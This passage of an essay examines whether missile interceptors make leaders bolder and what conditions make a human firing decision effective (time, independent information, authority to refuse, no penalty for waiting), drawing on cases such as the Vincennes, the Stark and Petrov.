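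Israel's decision to start a war with Iran in June 2025 looks like an example. Israel knew that Iran would fire hundreds of ballistic missiles at it, and it would have been much less likely to attack without interceptors. But it had other reasons for confidence. It had destroyed much of Iran's air defense the previous October, and it had badly weakened Hezbollah, which might otherwise have joined in with its rockets. There is no way to test how much the interceptors influenced the decision.

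The reply to the critics applies Schelling's argument about vulnerable forces to a whole country, which has its own reason to shoot first if it lacks a shield. A shield can also run out of interceptors. Israeli aircraft hunted Iranian launchers throughout the twelve days, which reduced the demand on a limited stock of interceptors. Even with strong defenses, Israel did not treat interception as a substitute for counterstrikes.

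Both arguments are plausible, and which one matters more probably depends on what the government wants. Interceptors give leaders who would rather not fight more time, but they also leave leaders who want to fight freer to do so. Neither argument depends much on automation. Leaders become bolder because they expect the interceptors to work, and they care little whether a sailor or a computer fires each one.

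### What makes a human decision effective

A human order restrains escalation only when the person is able to decide against firing and has some reason to. Four conditions matter most.

The person deciding needs time, but extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the facts or to talk to the other side. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that leaders often have to slow a crisis down so that cooler heads can prevail. The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes, while Israel's cabinet had five days in April 2024. But Israel took 25 days in October and struck much harder, and the officers at Qana had 15 minutes and still shelled the area around a UN compound.

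The person also needs **independent information**. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people verify the machine's output for themselves. In the earlier counterfire example, about 6.5% of a radar's launch points were false, which is above the limit of about 1% for firing back automatically. Suppose an officer sends a drone to look at each site, and it correctly rejects nine out of ten false launch points and confirms nine out of ten real ones. Only about 0.8% of the launch points it confirms are false, but the army does not fire at one in ten of the real launchers.

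A second screen showing the same radar track would leave the share at 6.5%, however many people looked at it. The drone can only check whether a launcher is there. In a false-flag attack it would find a real one in the right place, and the officer would still need evidence of who had put it there. The crew of the *Vincennes* could have used an independent opinion from the bridge of the *Sides*, but didn't.

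The third condition is **authority to refuse**. Petrov could report a false alarm on his own judgment, and Arkhipov's consent was necessary for a launch. An officer has much less power to stop a strike if refusing passes the request to someone more willing, or if standing orders already require firing at every confirmed launch point. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. In that case, the commanders who wrote the procedure are at fault, and better operator training won't correct the problem.

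Finally, there should be **no penalty for waiting**. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired in its own defense, and the Navy relieved its captain and reprimanded him. Fourteen months later, in the same waters, the captain of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that he took for an approaching fighter, killing 290 civilians. He kept his command. Any officer who compared the two cases could see that firing by mistake was safer for his career than failing to fire. Petrov said that his superiors in the Soviet army reprimanded him too, for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.

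The Navy has since punished the opposite mistake by relieving the captain of the *Gettysburg* for shooting down a friendly jet. Some pressure to fire is reasonable for an interception, because a captain who waits too long may lose the ship. Delaying a counterstrike seldom carries that risk. A commander who wants officers to check before they shell a launch site can tell them in advance that nobody will be punished for holding fire when the target is in doubt, even if the launcher gets away and fires again.
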